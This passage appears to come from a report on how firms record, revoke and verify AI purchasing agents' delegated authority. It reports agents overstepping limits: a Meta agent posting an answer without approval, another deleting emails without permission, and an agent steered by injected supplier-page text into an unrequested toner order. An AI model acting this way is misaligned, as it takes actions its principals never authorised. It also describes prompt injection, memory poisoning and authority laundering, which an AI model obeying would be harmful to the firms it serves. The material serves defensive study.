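Polling doesn't automatically repair a failed push. In the software used, once the receiver has acknowledged a message, the sender treats it as delivered and doesn't offer it again. A separate repair route helps but adds traffic. In a model of 1,000 gateways with 20 percent of the signals suppressed, push with repair let through about 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway, compared with 51 for regular polling of a log. With 50 percent suppressed, push with repair needed 9.5 messages per gateway, exceeding the preset limit of 8.1.

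The firm can avoid relying on signals if the supplier checks C's authority online before accepting each order. This adds a short delay, but outages are the bigger problem. A checking service as reliable as Google's Zanzibar would be down for about five minutes a year at most, while one available 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours. During an outage, the supplier has to refuse every order or accept some that the firm has forbidden. Pushed signals can create a similar dilemma, because an issuer that waits for every agent to confirm may get stuck when one is offline.

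When no current answer is available, it is better to refuse payments, but agents can usually keep reading price lists based on a recent answer. Short-lived tokens are a sensible backup for signals. If a message is lost, an agent can keep acting on an outdated delegation for at most 15 minutes, provided that the server checks the delegation before it issues another token.

Firms seem better prepared for Friday's change than for Wednesday's. In the Aembit survey, 49 percent said they contain an agent by disabling its identity or revoking its tokens, but only 33 percent said they change its access policies in real time. Cutting off C on Wednesday would stop orders that Dana and Omar are still entitled to make.

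### Dana's two changes under each design

The table compares the designs in their simplest form, under three assumptions. In the register design, C got its latest 15-minute token at 9:55 on Wednesday. C's carried credential has no short expiry or online condition. In the graph, C's authority depends on Dana's present authority.

| Design | At 10:05 on Wednesday | After Friday | Who has to notice |
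|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Dana's limit is 5,000 and C is active, but C's token works until 10:10 | Dana's account is inactive; C stays active for Omar | The administrator who closes the account |
| Credential | C still has 12,000 for Dana | The same, until the supplier cancels the token | Someone at the firm who knows which suppliers to tell |
| Live graph | C has 5,000 for Dana and 3,000 for Omar | C has only Omar's 3,000 | Whoever enters each change |
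| Log | Orders so far and the delegation behind each, but not the new limit | Dana's old orders, and any new one in Dana's name | An auditor, after the event |

The live graph gives the best answer on both days, but only if somebody updates it. The finance department knows about Wednesday's cut and the personnel department knows about Friday's departure, but perhaps neither knows that C exists. A firm that connects both departments' systems to the graph doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. With carried credentials, whoever is responsible for noticing these changes has to know about every supplier that accepts Dana's tokens.

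The log is the slowest of the four, but it can expose a failure in the others. If C places an order for Dana the following Monday, an auditor who compares the log with the staff list will see that something went wrong. The register and the graph could both look correct while a supplier kept accepting an old token.

### How to measure the delay

Firms could find out how current their records are by withdrawing test delegations and timing how long the change takes to take effect. They could base the test on Liu and colleagues' six stages. Before each test, the firm lists every gateway, the test orders and the period it will watch. It then cuts a limit or ends a delegation, collects a confirmation from each gateway, and checks the supplier's own records for orders that went through. A forbidden order that went through still counts as a failure, even if the gateway later confirms the change.

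In eight test cases from Liu and colleagues, only one withdrawal was complete. Checking only that the receiver had stored the withdrawal made all eight look complete, and stopping at the gateways' confirmations made six look complete. Also checking for actual effects gave the right answer in every case, although the researchers had designed the cases themselves.

Their experiments show what happens after a particular fault but not how often such faults occur. To measure the frequency, firms would have to run the test at random times for months, on the connections their agents actually use. They should measure the delay from when a manager decides on the change, since an administrator may take longer to enter it than the network takes to deliver it. Because a system that refuses every order would otherwise get a perfect score, each test should include orders that ought to succeed, such as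 one for $4,000 after Dana's limit falls to $5,000.

The test covers only gateways on the firm's list, so it would miss Dana's toner agent and its permanent key. The firm could plant a few harmless agents of that kind without telling the people who run the search, then record how many they find and how long each takes to find. If the slowest of several hundred withdrawals took less than a minute and the search found nearly every planted agent within a day, the firm could reasonably let agents make small payments based on its record. If a few withdrawals took hours, it would need an online check before every payment.

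## Whether valid authority shows that the principal wanted the action

Omar asked for paper, but C spent $2,500 of his budget on toner. Even a complete and current record of who authorised C would confirm that C was entitled to place the order, but it would not show who wanted the toner.

If text on the supplier's page steered C, it was the page's author who wanted the action. Strangers were steering other people's programs in this way long before AI agents existed.

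### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) describes the classic example of a confused deputy, a compiler that overwrote a billing file around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story nearly true. The compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, was in a system directory called SYSX. Staff had changed it to collect usage statistics in a file there, so they gave it permission to write to any file in the directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When a user named the billing file, which was also in SYSX, the compiler's permission allowed it to overwrite the records.

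None of the obvious repairs worked. The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to SYSX, but some users had proper access to it. Refusing the billing file by name would have meant updating the compiler for every new sensitive file. The code had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

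Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from its licence, but no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy proposed using capabilities instead. The compiler would use its own capability for the statistics file and one supplied by the user for the output.

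A confused deputy can look like ordinary delegation, since in both cases a program does something that the requester couldn't do directly. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the requester was entitled to cause the action. A shopper can't move money between banks but is entitled to have a payment service do so, whereas the Tymshare user wasn't entitled to cause any change to the bills.

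### How text becomes an instruction

The compiler at least received the user's request in a fixed place, as a file name. A language model gets everything as text in a single input, including the firm's standing rules, Omar's request, the supplier's page and messages from other agents. The model is supposed to treat the page as information about products, but the format doesn't guarantee that it will. If the page contains a sentence that reads like a request, the model may carry it out.

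Security researchers call this prompt injection. The person who wrote the sentence doesn't need a password or a stolen token, because C already has a valid token. As *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The effect can also be delayed, because C may save a note from the page in its memory and later treat it as something it already knows. Surapani and colleagues cite experiments in which agents could be more vulnerable to planted memories than to direct injection.

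Hardy's solution helps less here. The compiler's code was fixed, so it would always have used the user's capability for the user's output, whereas C decides which capability to use, and for what, by reading text. Surapani and colleagues argue that under a strict capability system, untrusted text can't make an agent use unrelated authority. This protects Dana's budget from a page that C reads while working for Omar, if C holds only Omar's capability at the time. But it doesn't prevent the toner order, which uses Omar's budget, the one C is supposed to use.

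Developers also train models to give outside text less weight than users' instructions, and filter out suspicious text. Both lower the success rate of attacks, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 64 percent. Surapani and colleagues therefore want a further check that doesn't depend on how the model interprets what it reads.

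### Checking authority and source together

Their check uses the two graphs that they keep separate, one of delegations and one of where content came from and where it may go. Before an action, software consults both to determine whether the agent has the authority to take it and whether the content that prompted the action was allowed to prompt it. The supplier's site belongs in both graphs, because C may place orders there and also reads text there that nobody at the firm wrote.

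In the worked example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one of the invitations contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The software has labelled the invitation as untrusted, so it blocks the assistant from looking up the salary or sending the email without having to recognise the request as malicious. But the example doesn't show what the second graph adds. The user had only given the assistant permission to read the calendar, so the delegation graph alone would have stopped both actions.

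C's toner order is a better test. Omar asks for about $2,500 worth of paper, A passes the request on, and C opens the supplier's site. A product description there contains text aimed at purchasing software, and C then proposes to buy toner.

| Check | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: is the chain in force? | Omar–A–C, no withdrawal | Pass |
| Authority: is the order within scope? | Supplies, 2,500 of 3,000 dollars | Pass |
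| Source of the amount | Omar's request | Pass |
| Source of the price | The supplier's price list, which the firm accepts for prices | Pass |
| Source of the choice of toner | A product description on the supplier's page | Fail |

The order fails because, under the firm's rules, only the principal's request may determine what kind of goods C buys. The firm needs a separate rule for each part of the order. If it refused every order that the supplier's page had influenced, C could never buy anything, because C must read the price there before ordering.

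This check is less useful when the request is vague. If Omar had asked for "whatever is good value", the page could legitimately influence the choice. The check may also miss mistakes that the page didn't cause. If C simply misreads "paper" as "toner", the software may trace the choice to Omar's own request and let the order through. Catching that mistake requires comparing the order with what Omar wrote.

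Where the check takes place also matters. Software close to the agent can identify which text influenced an order, but a sub-agent may be able to bypass it. A check at the supplier is harder to avoid, but the supplier sees only a valid token and an ordinary order for toner. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking in several places. They also list keeping track of sources when a model summarises as an unsolved problem. If A condenses B's long report into two lines for C, software may no longer be able to identify which words came from the price list.

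### Authority laundering

An action can also go wrong without any one step looking suspicious. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for a chain of steps that are each permitted but together depart from what the principal intended.

Suppose the firm has negotiated confidential prices with its supplier. B may read them, A may ask B for a report, and C may attach a note to an order with a different supplier. B reports the prices, A passes them to C hoping for a better deal, and C puts them in the note. Each agent acted within its grant, but together they gave the prices to a competitor of the firm's supplier, which Dana would have refused to do.

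Laundering can also let an agent use a permission it lacks. B can't place orders, but it can ask C to place one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this works only if the receiving agent assumes that someone has approved the request. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise some invoices, and one message in the inbox contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

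*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes writing the purpose into each grant, along with the kinds of data the agent may use, what it may do with them and where the results may go. Attenuation then applies to every item:

```
purpose(child)       within   purpose(parent)
data(child)          within   data(parent)
operations(child)    within   operations(parent)
destinations(child)  within   destinations(parent)
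depth(child)         <        depth(parent)
```

Depth is the number of further delegations allowed. In the paper's example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract hands the formatting to a worker that may send results only to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the software refuses to create the grant, so the worker never gets permission to send results there. A similar rule could keep the negotiated prices out of C's note if somebody had marked them as confidential.

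*Bounded Agents* adds budgets for the whole chain, covering its depth, total potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing use. The system keeps the totals, and agents can't raise the budgets. This would help if the firm wanted a person to see any purchase above 2,000 dollars. C could place five orders of 600 dollars without triggering a rule about single orders, but a total for the chain would reach 3,000 dollars and exceed the limit.

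Combinations of information are harder to limit than combinations of payments because there is no obvious way to add up information. Of the ten families of mechanisms that Surapani and colleagues assessed, eight did nothing to limit what an agent may piece together beyond its task, and the other two limited it only partially.

### The incident at Meta

In March 2026, an in-house agent at Meta posted an answer on an internal forum, apparently without its user having asked it to. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. The user, an engineer, had asked the agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on the forum. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer was meant only for the engineer, and the agent posted it without approval. Another employee followed the advice,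 which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only provided a response. Clayton said the employee knew the response came from a bot and could have avoided the problem by knowing better or doing other checks. That's a reasonable point about the data exposure, which took a human decision, but it doesn't explain the post. The agent was evidently able to post on the forum, and The Verge says it isn't clear whether the engineer had planned to publish the answer. So the public account doesn't establish what the agent's user wanted.

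The Verge doesn't describe Meta's access records. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. That conclusion would normally rest on logs of who opened what. Such logs would probably show little about how the incident began, since a forum post and a change by an employee with valid access both look routine. For those two hours, the systems also gave access to people Meta had never meant to have it, so a simple check of permissions would have found nothing wrong.

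No attacker was involved in this Meta case or in others. A month earlier, The Verge reports, a Meta employee asked an OpenClaw agent to sort an inbox and it deleted emails without permission. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that Muse's unprompted actions had made employees worry that it was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, describes one employee whom Muse reminded, on a personal phone, to answer a sister's message on the encrypted service Signal. If the employee had once let Muse read notifications, that permission covered the reminder, even though the employee hadn't had such a use in mind.

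### What tests have shown so far

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. They identified 118 distinct risks. Responses had been built or tested for 32 of these and only proposed for 70, while the other 16 had none. They found no demonstrated response that reliably keeps an invalid authorisation, or false evidence, from leading to a consequential action. In the cases they cite, both from a single study, an invalid approval led to a booking and a premise planted by an attacker led to a binding transaction.

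This finding is narrow because Chen and colleagues left out papers that introduced a defence without also documenting a risk involving several people. A defence tested on one person's agent would therefore usually fall outside their review. They did include tested safeguards such as least privilege, extra approvals and records of where instructions came from, but they found no evidence that such controls hold up all the way from the original authorisation to the final action.

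Defences that track the source of instructions have done well in simpler settings. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one of the best tested, CaMeL. It works out the plan from the user's request alone, before the agent has read any outside text. A separate program then carries out the plan and tracks where each value came from. A supplier's page can therefore fill in a price but can't add a step to the plan. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system, which is a modest loss for an agent that spends money.

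Task Shield checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. In its AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, about 2 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed about 70 percent of its tasks. The check comes closer to testing what the principal wanted, but it relies on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. CaMeL's guarantee is firmer but doesn't cover whether the price on the page is true.

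These results don't contradict the review. AgentDojo tests one agent working for one user, and Surapani and colleagues found no evidence for this family of defences beyond a single organisation. C's order involves two principals, a lead agent that summarises, and an outside supplier. A firm has good reason to use source tracking inside its own systems now, but much less reason to assume it will still work once an order has passed through several companies' agents.

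### Why attribution is still worth having

Even a perfect chain of authority can't show that Omar wanted toner. The firm should keep one mainly because it limits the damage from an injected instruction. Surapani and colleagues point out that this damage depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, however crude or clever the text is. C's own delegation caps the loss at 3,000 dollars, a limit that would not apply if C used Omar's password.

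The chain also gives people a starting point for assigning responsibility. They can trace the toner back to Omar and then to his request for paper, and conclude that something went wrong between the request and the order. If the firm has also recorded the sources, it can see that the supplier's page was involved and raise this with the supplier. Closing the attribution gap in the logs isn't enough for this, because a record of authority without the request would name Omar as the person behind the toner, which could be worse for him than having no record.

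Signatures don't show that the principal wanted the action either. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proving that the holder of a key signed something, which is routine, from proving that a person understood and intended a particular result, which remains unsolved. They argue that more cryptography won't solve it, because the model's reasoning between the request and the action leaves no cryptographic trace. They suggest either asking a person before consequential actions or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction. A formal proof looks feasible for an instruction like "2,500 dollars' worth of paper from this supplier", but "keep the office stocked" specifies hardly anything to prove an order against.

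### How to find out how far intent can be recorded

Researchers could measure this directly by having several hundred employees give requests to purchasing agents, some narrow and some vague, and asking each employee whether the resulting order was what they wanted. Some orders should contain planted faults, such as a misreading, a choice steered by a web page, or a purchase split into small pieces. Auditors who haven't seen the employees' answers would then judge from the records whether each order was wanted. One group would get only the delegation chain, another would also get the original request, and a third would get the request and the source of each part of the order.

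If the third group nearly always agreed with the employees, firms could treat such a record as good evidence of intent. If it agreed only on narrow requests, firms should let agents spend money only on narrow requests. The researchers should also ask the employees the same questions again a week later. If employees contradict their own earlier answers in 10 percent of cases, auditors can't reasonably be expected to match those answers much more than 90 percent of the time.

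The gap that Chen and colleagues found needs a separate test. Researchers would plant invalid approvals in workflows that cross at least two organisations and count how many lead to a completed order. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below about 1 percent. Attackers adapt, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with people who know how the controls work and try to beat them.

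## Whether people can read the record and act on it

A delegation record can be complete and current and still be useless to the people who have to make decisions with it. The supplier's software can check a signed delegation chain in a fraction of a second, but Omar would see only keys, hashes and dates, and couldn't tell from them that C was about to buy toner.

### What each reader needs

Most readers have a narrow question, and a few lines are usually enough to answer it.

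| Reader | Question | Smallest view |
|---|---|---|
| Omar, a manager | What is C about to buy with my budget? | The goods, price and supplier, next to what Omar asked for |
| The security officer | Which agents can still spend Dana's money, and what else stops if I cut them off? | One line per agent, with its limit, its other principals and a button that ends only Dana's part |
| The auditor | Who authorised the 10:20 order? | The chain, the limits in force at 10:20, the original request and any approval |
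| The supplier | Will the firm stand behind this order? | The firm's name, a yes or no for this amount, and a contact |

Software should produce all four views from the same record, since separate lists soon disagree. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), a private customer whose agent uses an account at a shop or bank should know which agent has access, what data it can see, how long the access lasts, what the agent may do and which actions need separate confirmation. Ending the access should also stop any actions the agent has already queued.

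A list with one line per agent is too long to review when a lead agent has thousands of sub-agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight at that scale as deciding which agents deserve a person's attention. The officer's list could show A on a single line, with the number of sub-agents under it and the most they can spend in total. The officer could then open any branches that look odd.

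### Displays of who may do what

Researchers were testing ways to display people's permissions long before anyone needed to display those of AI agents. In *Expandable grids for visualizing*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008) had 36 people set file permissions in Windows XP and found that a grid worked far better than Windows' own screens. CERIAS's *Expandable Grids* explains that the grid lists users and groups along the top and files down the side, and each cell shows one user's access to one file.

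For the purchasing example, a grid on Thursday might look like this, ignoring money already spent:

| | Dana's budget | Omar's budget | Price lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 5,000 | up to 8,000 | read |
| B | none | none | read |
| C | up to 5,000 | up to 3,000 | none |

The officer can read C's line without working out how the limits on each chain combine, which helps because people find such rules hard. In *More than skin deep*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011) gave 54 people six tasks and varied how the system settled conflicts between a rule that allowed access and one that denied it. The method significantly affected accuracy in five of the tasks, with differences of up to 78 percent.

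Many organisations also review their staff's permissions periodically. In interviews for *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), reviewers said they had trouble with the scale, technical complexity and frequency of this work. They need to know a person's job and access history as well as their permissions. AuthzMap, a display designed with this in mind, made reviews more efficient than two existing interfaces did in most scenarios, according to LERSSE's *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*.

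There are prototypes for agents but no comparable evidence. *AC4A* (2026) describes a dashboard that can list an agent's active permissions in plain sentences and lets the user remove them at any time. There appears to be no published user study of a display that shows delegations between agents or an authority graph. A grid is a sensible first guess based on the older studies, but they covered people's access to files and company systems, so they can't show whether a manager would understand an agent that acts for two people.

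Even a good display doesn't help if nobody opens it. *Proximity Displays for Access Control* points out that people treat access control as a secondary task and rarely visit a website to manage it. Omar is more likely to notice what C can still spend if the amount is on the page where he asks for supplies.

### What the grid leaves out

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, is the best-known account of this kind of simplification. Scott used "legibility" for a state's ability to see its land and people clearly enough to tax, conscript and govern them. Permanent surnames and standard land maps let an official deal with a village without knowing anyone there, and the grid does roughly the same for the security officer.

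Scott's main warning comes from German forestry. In the eighteenth century, officials began to treat a forest as a quantity of timber, and foresters then replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce that were easy to count. The first planting grew very well. The next did much worse because the foresters had cleared away undergrowth and other life that had kept the soil healthy, which the accounts did not record.

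The grid also leaves out information the officer needs. It shows that B can't spend anything, but it doesn't show that B's reports influence which supplier A chooses. Dana's column has two cells of 5,000, which look like 10,000 dollars in total, although A and C draw on the same 5,000. The officer needs to see the total for each budget, the limit for each agent, and who can influence whom.

People also adapt to what the display measures, as the foresters did. If a manager sees only large orders, staff will learn to split their requests into smaller ones. Scott was also writing about power, which matters here because a record that helps Omar follow C also helps his employer follow him. This is another reason to show each reader only a small part of the record.

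### What people do with permission requests

People see permission requests more often than any other part of the record, so research on these requests provides the best evidence of how people read it.

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions once, just before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others in a laboratory. In both studies, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3 percent of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant, and 42 percent of the laboratory group didn't know the permissions existed. The warnings did work for a minority, since a fifth of the laboratory group could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

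Coding agents ask for approval far more often, and while the user is trying to get something else done. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of individual requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped about 90 percent.

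The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, so people may well take more care with their own files. Anthropic also used the result to justify a new default in its own product. But when Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 working developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61 percent. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43 percent among those who didn't. Only 20 percent logged or audited what their agents did.

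In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the true ones are probably worse.

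The problem is partly how the requests are worded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. A short command that looks routine can run a long script that the user never sees.

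### Office tasks and rules set in advance

Developers are an unusual group, and Dana and Omar are not among them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them.

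One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that a model had picked out for review. The third began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The table shows how often people approved some of the seven extra actions when the software asked them:

| Extra action | Asked every time | Model chose what to ask | Own rule was "ask" |
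|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy a 25-dollar lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who set their own rules approved the most. Part of this could be selection, because anyone who chose "never" for a category was left out of the last column for it. But selection can't explain all of it, because 60 percent of the extra actions went ahead in the group with rules when automatic decisions are included, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided every time. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they settled little in advance.

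Yan counted actions that the task didn't require, even though people sometimes want such actions, so the percentages overstate how often people approved something they would regret. Nearly everybody approved the call to the airport, for example, presumably because it seemed helpful. The money and the messages were also imaginary, and Yan assigned some late recruits directly to the group with rules.

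People can also miss a problem even when they look carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily spotted faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults in plausible code that passed the checks, and remained highly confident. A faulty toner order that arrives with the right price and supplier likewise looks plausible and passes checks.

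### Approving a flight plan

The reflexive approvals that NIST warned of in August resemble a known weakness in logins, where attackers keep sending requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. NIST adds that organisations ask for approval partly so that a person can't later deny having authorised an action, and that a reflexive click undermines this. If Dana has already approved 60 orders in an afternoon, approving the next one is weak evidence that Dana knew what it was for, but the firm may still blame Dana for it.

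As one remedy, NIST points to "flight plans", which AI companies are developing. The user approves a set of actions before the agent starts. Omar's might read:

> Buy paper for the main office from the usual supplier. Spend up to 2,500 dollars in one order, by Friday. Ask again before buying anything else.

Anthropic's data offer some support. Users reject 39 percent of its coding agent's plans but only 3 percent of individual requests, so they evidently read plans more critically. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they have spotted a danger. Yan's results are a reason not to assume that deciding in advance protects people, although a plan for one job is much more specific than a standing rule about spending money.

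A plan also has to be specific enough to check and narrow enough to limit the agent's access. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details, such as a wrong delivery address. South observes that approving a flexible agent's work in advance conflicts with giving it only the access it needs, since a plan that allows for surprises has to be broad. Software should therefore enforce the plan's limits and send C back to Omar for approval when an order falls outside them.

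### Why people should still approve high-impact actions

Asking Omar may still be worthwhile even if a person adds only six catches to an automated check's 937. Those testers were reading routine requests all session, whereas a firm can ask about far fewer actions. Suppose its agents place 200 orders a day. A manager who gives each one ten seconds spends 33 minutes. In the same time, the manager could review the ten most consequential orders for more than three minutes each, long enough to open the original request and compare it with the order.

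People seem to look harder when more is at stake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 36 percent of developers often let agents connect to the internet or outside tools without close review, while 21 percent did the same for reading secrets or other sensitive files. But even when fresh, the testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands, so human checks should supplement automated ones.

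Omar also knows what he meant if he wrote only "supplies", whereas software can only compare the order with his written request. Requiring a tap on Omar's own phone stops a hijacked C from completing a purchase alone, even if Omar is a mediocre reviewer. The software should limit repeat requests so that C can't keep sending them until he gives in.

Anthropic's figures make the best case against manual approval, but the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly says that low-risk steps may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. For the largest orders, the firm could follow *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) and add a second reviewer. That paper also warns that overseeing agents wears down the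 abilities needed to do it well, so the firm shouldn't give the whole job to one person.

### An approval record for C's order

Suppose the firm requires approval for any order above 2,000 dollars. A record for the 10:20 order could look like this:

```
agent          agent-C, instructed by agent-A
principal      omar
delegation     del-77 (A to C), under del-52 (Omar to A)
action         order 100 boxes of paper at 25 dollars each
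               from supplier.example, deliver to main office
shown to Omar  "Agent C wants to buy 100 boxes of paper for
               2,500 dollars. You asked for: paper, about
               2,500 dollars. Deliver to: main office."
fingerprint    hash of the action and the text shown
confirmed      omar, passkey on own phone, Wed 10:19
expires        Wed 10:30
uses           one, used Wed 10:20
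```

A passkey is a secret key on a person's device that signs only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. C can't produce that signature unless it controls the phone. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), the approver's device receives a summary of a single action. The signature covers a hash of it, as with the payment mandates. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar scheme, SUDP, which ties the approval to a standardised description of the operation.

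Many logs would lack the line with the text Omar saw. A hash proves that the order didn't change after he approved it, but he can't read a hash. An ordinary program should write the text from the fields of the order, because if C wrote it, C could describe toner as paper. The text also puts the order next to the request, so Omar can see "toner" beside "You asked for: paper". Dissanayake and colleagues found that people notice visible failures, and this layout makes the mismatch visible.

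Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, works through a similar record for an employee who asks an agent to request access to a dashboard. A simple single-use rule mishandles a retry when the system has saved the request but its reply never arrived. In Vuppala's example, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and doesn't create a second request. With the same rule, C could retry after a timeout without buying the paper twice. Before granting access, Vuppala's system also checks that the approver still has the authority to approve. For C, that means checking Omar's limit at 10:20 as well as at 10:19.

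When Omar refuses, the record should state what he refused. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, C may respond to "no" by finding cheaper toner when Omar meant to reject the whole approach. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may just be tired.

The record is good evidence that Omar's phone confirmed this order after receiving this text, but it can't prove that he read it. The firm could also store how long the text was on the screen and how many requests Omar had handled that hour. An auditor would then give less weight to a two-second approval at the end of a long list, though staff may object to having their attention timed.

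### A timed test

Researchers could settle much of this by timing people as they withdraw agents' authority. They would build a mock firm with several hundred agents, many of them shared, and recruit 300 managers and IT staff. Participants would try to stop every agent from spending Dana's money without interrupting anyone else's orders. A third would get the raw logs and tokens, a third a drawing of the authority graph, and a third a grid with a plain sentence for each agent.

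Researchers should measure speed because the agents keep placing orders during the search. They should also record how many agents each person missed, how many they stopped by mistake, and how sure they were that they had finished. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* would add measures of mental load and how well people recover from an error. With 100 people in each group, a difference between a 90 percent success rate for one display and 75 percent for another would be unlikely to be due to chance.

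Approvals need a longer trial in real offices, because managers take time to get bored. For two months, one group of managers would approve every order, a second would approve only orders above $2,000, and a third would approve a flight plan for each job. The researchers would plant a faulty order about once in every 200, with the supplier's agreement not to ship it, and compare how many faulty orders each group caught and how much time the managers spent.

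If most people using the best display could cut off Dana's agents within a few minutes and leave Omar's orders alone, firms could trust managers to do it. If trained officers still left some of her agents running, software should cut them off as soon as Dana's account closes, and a person should check the result.
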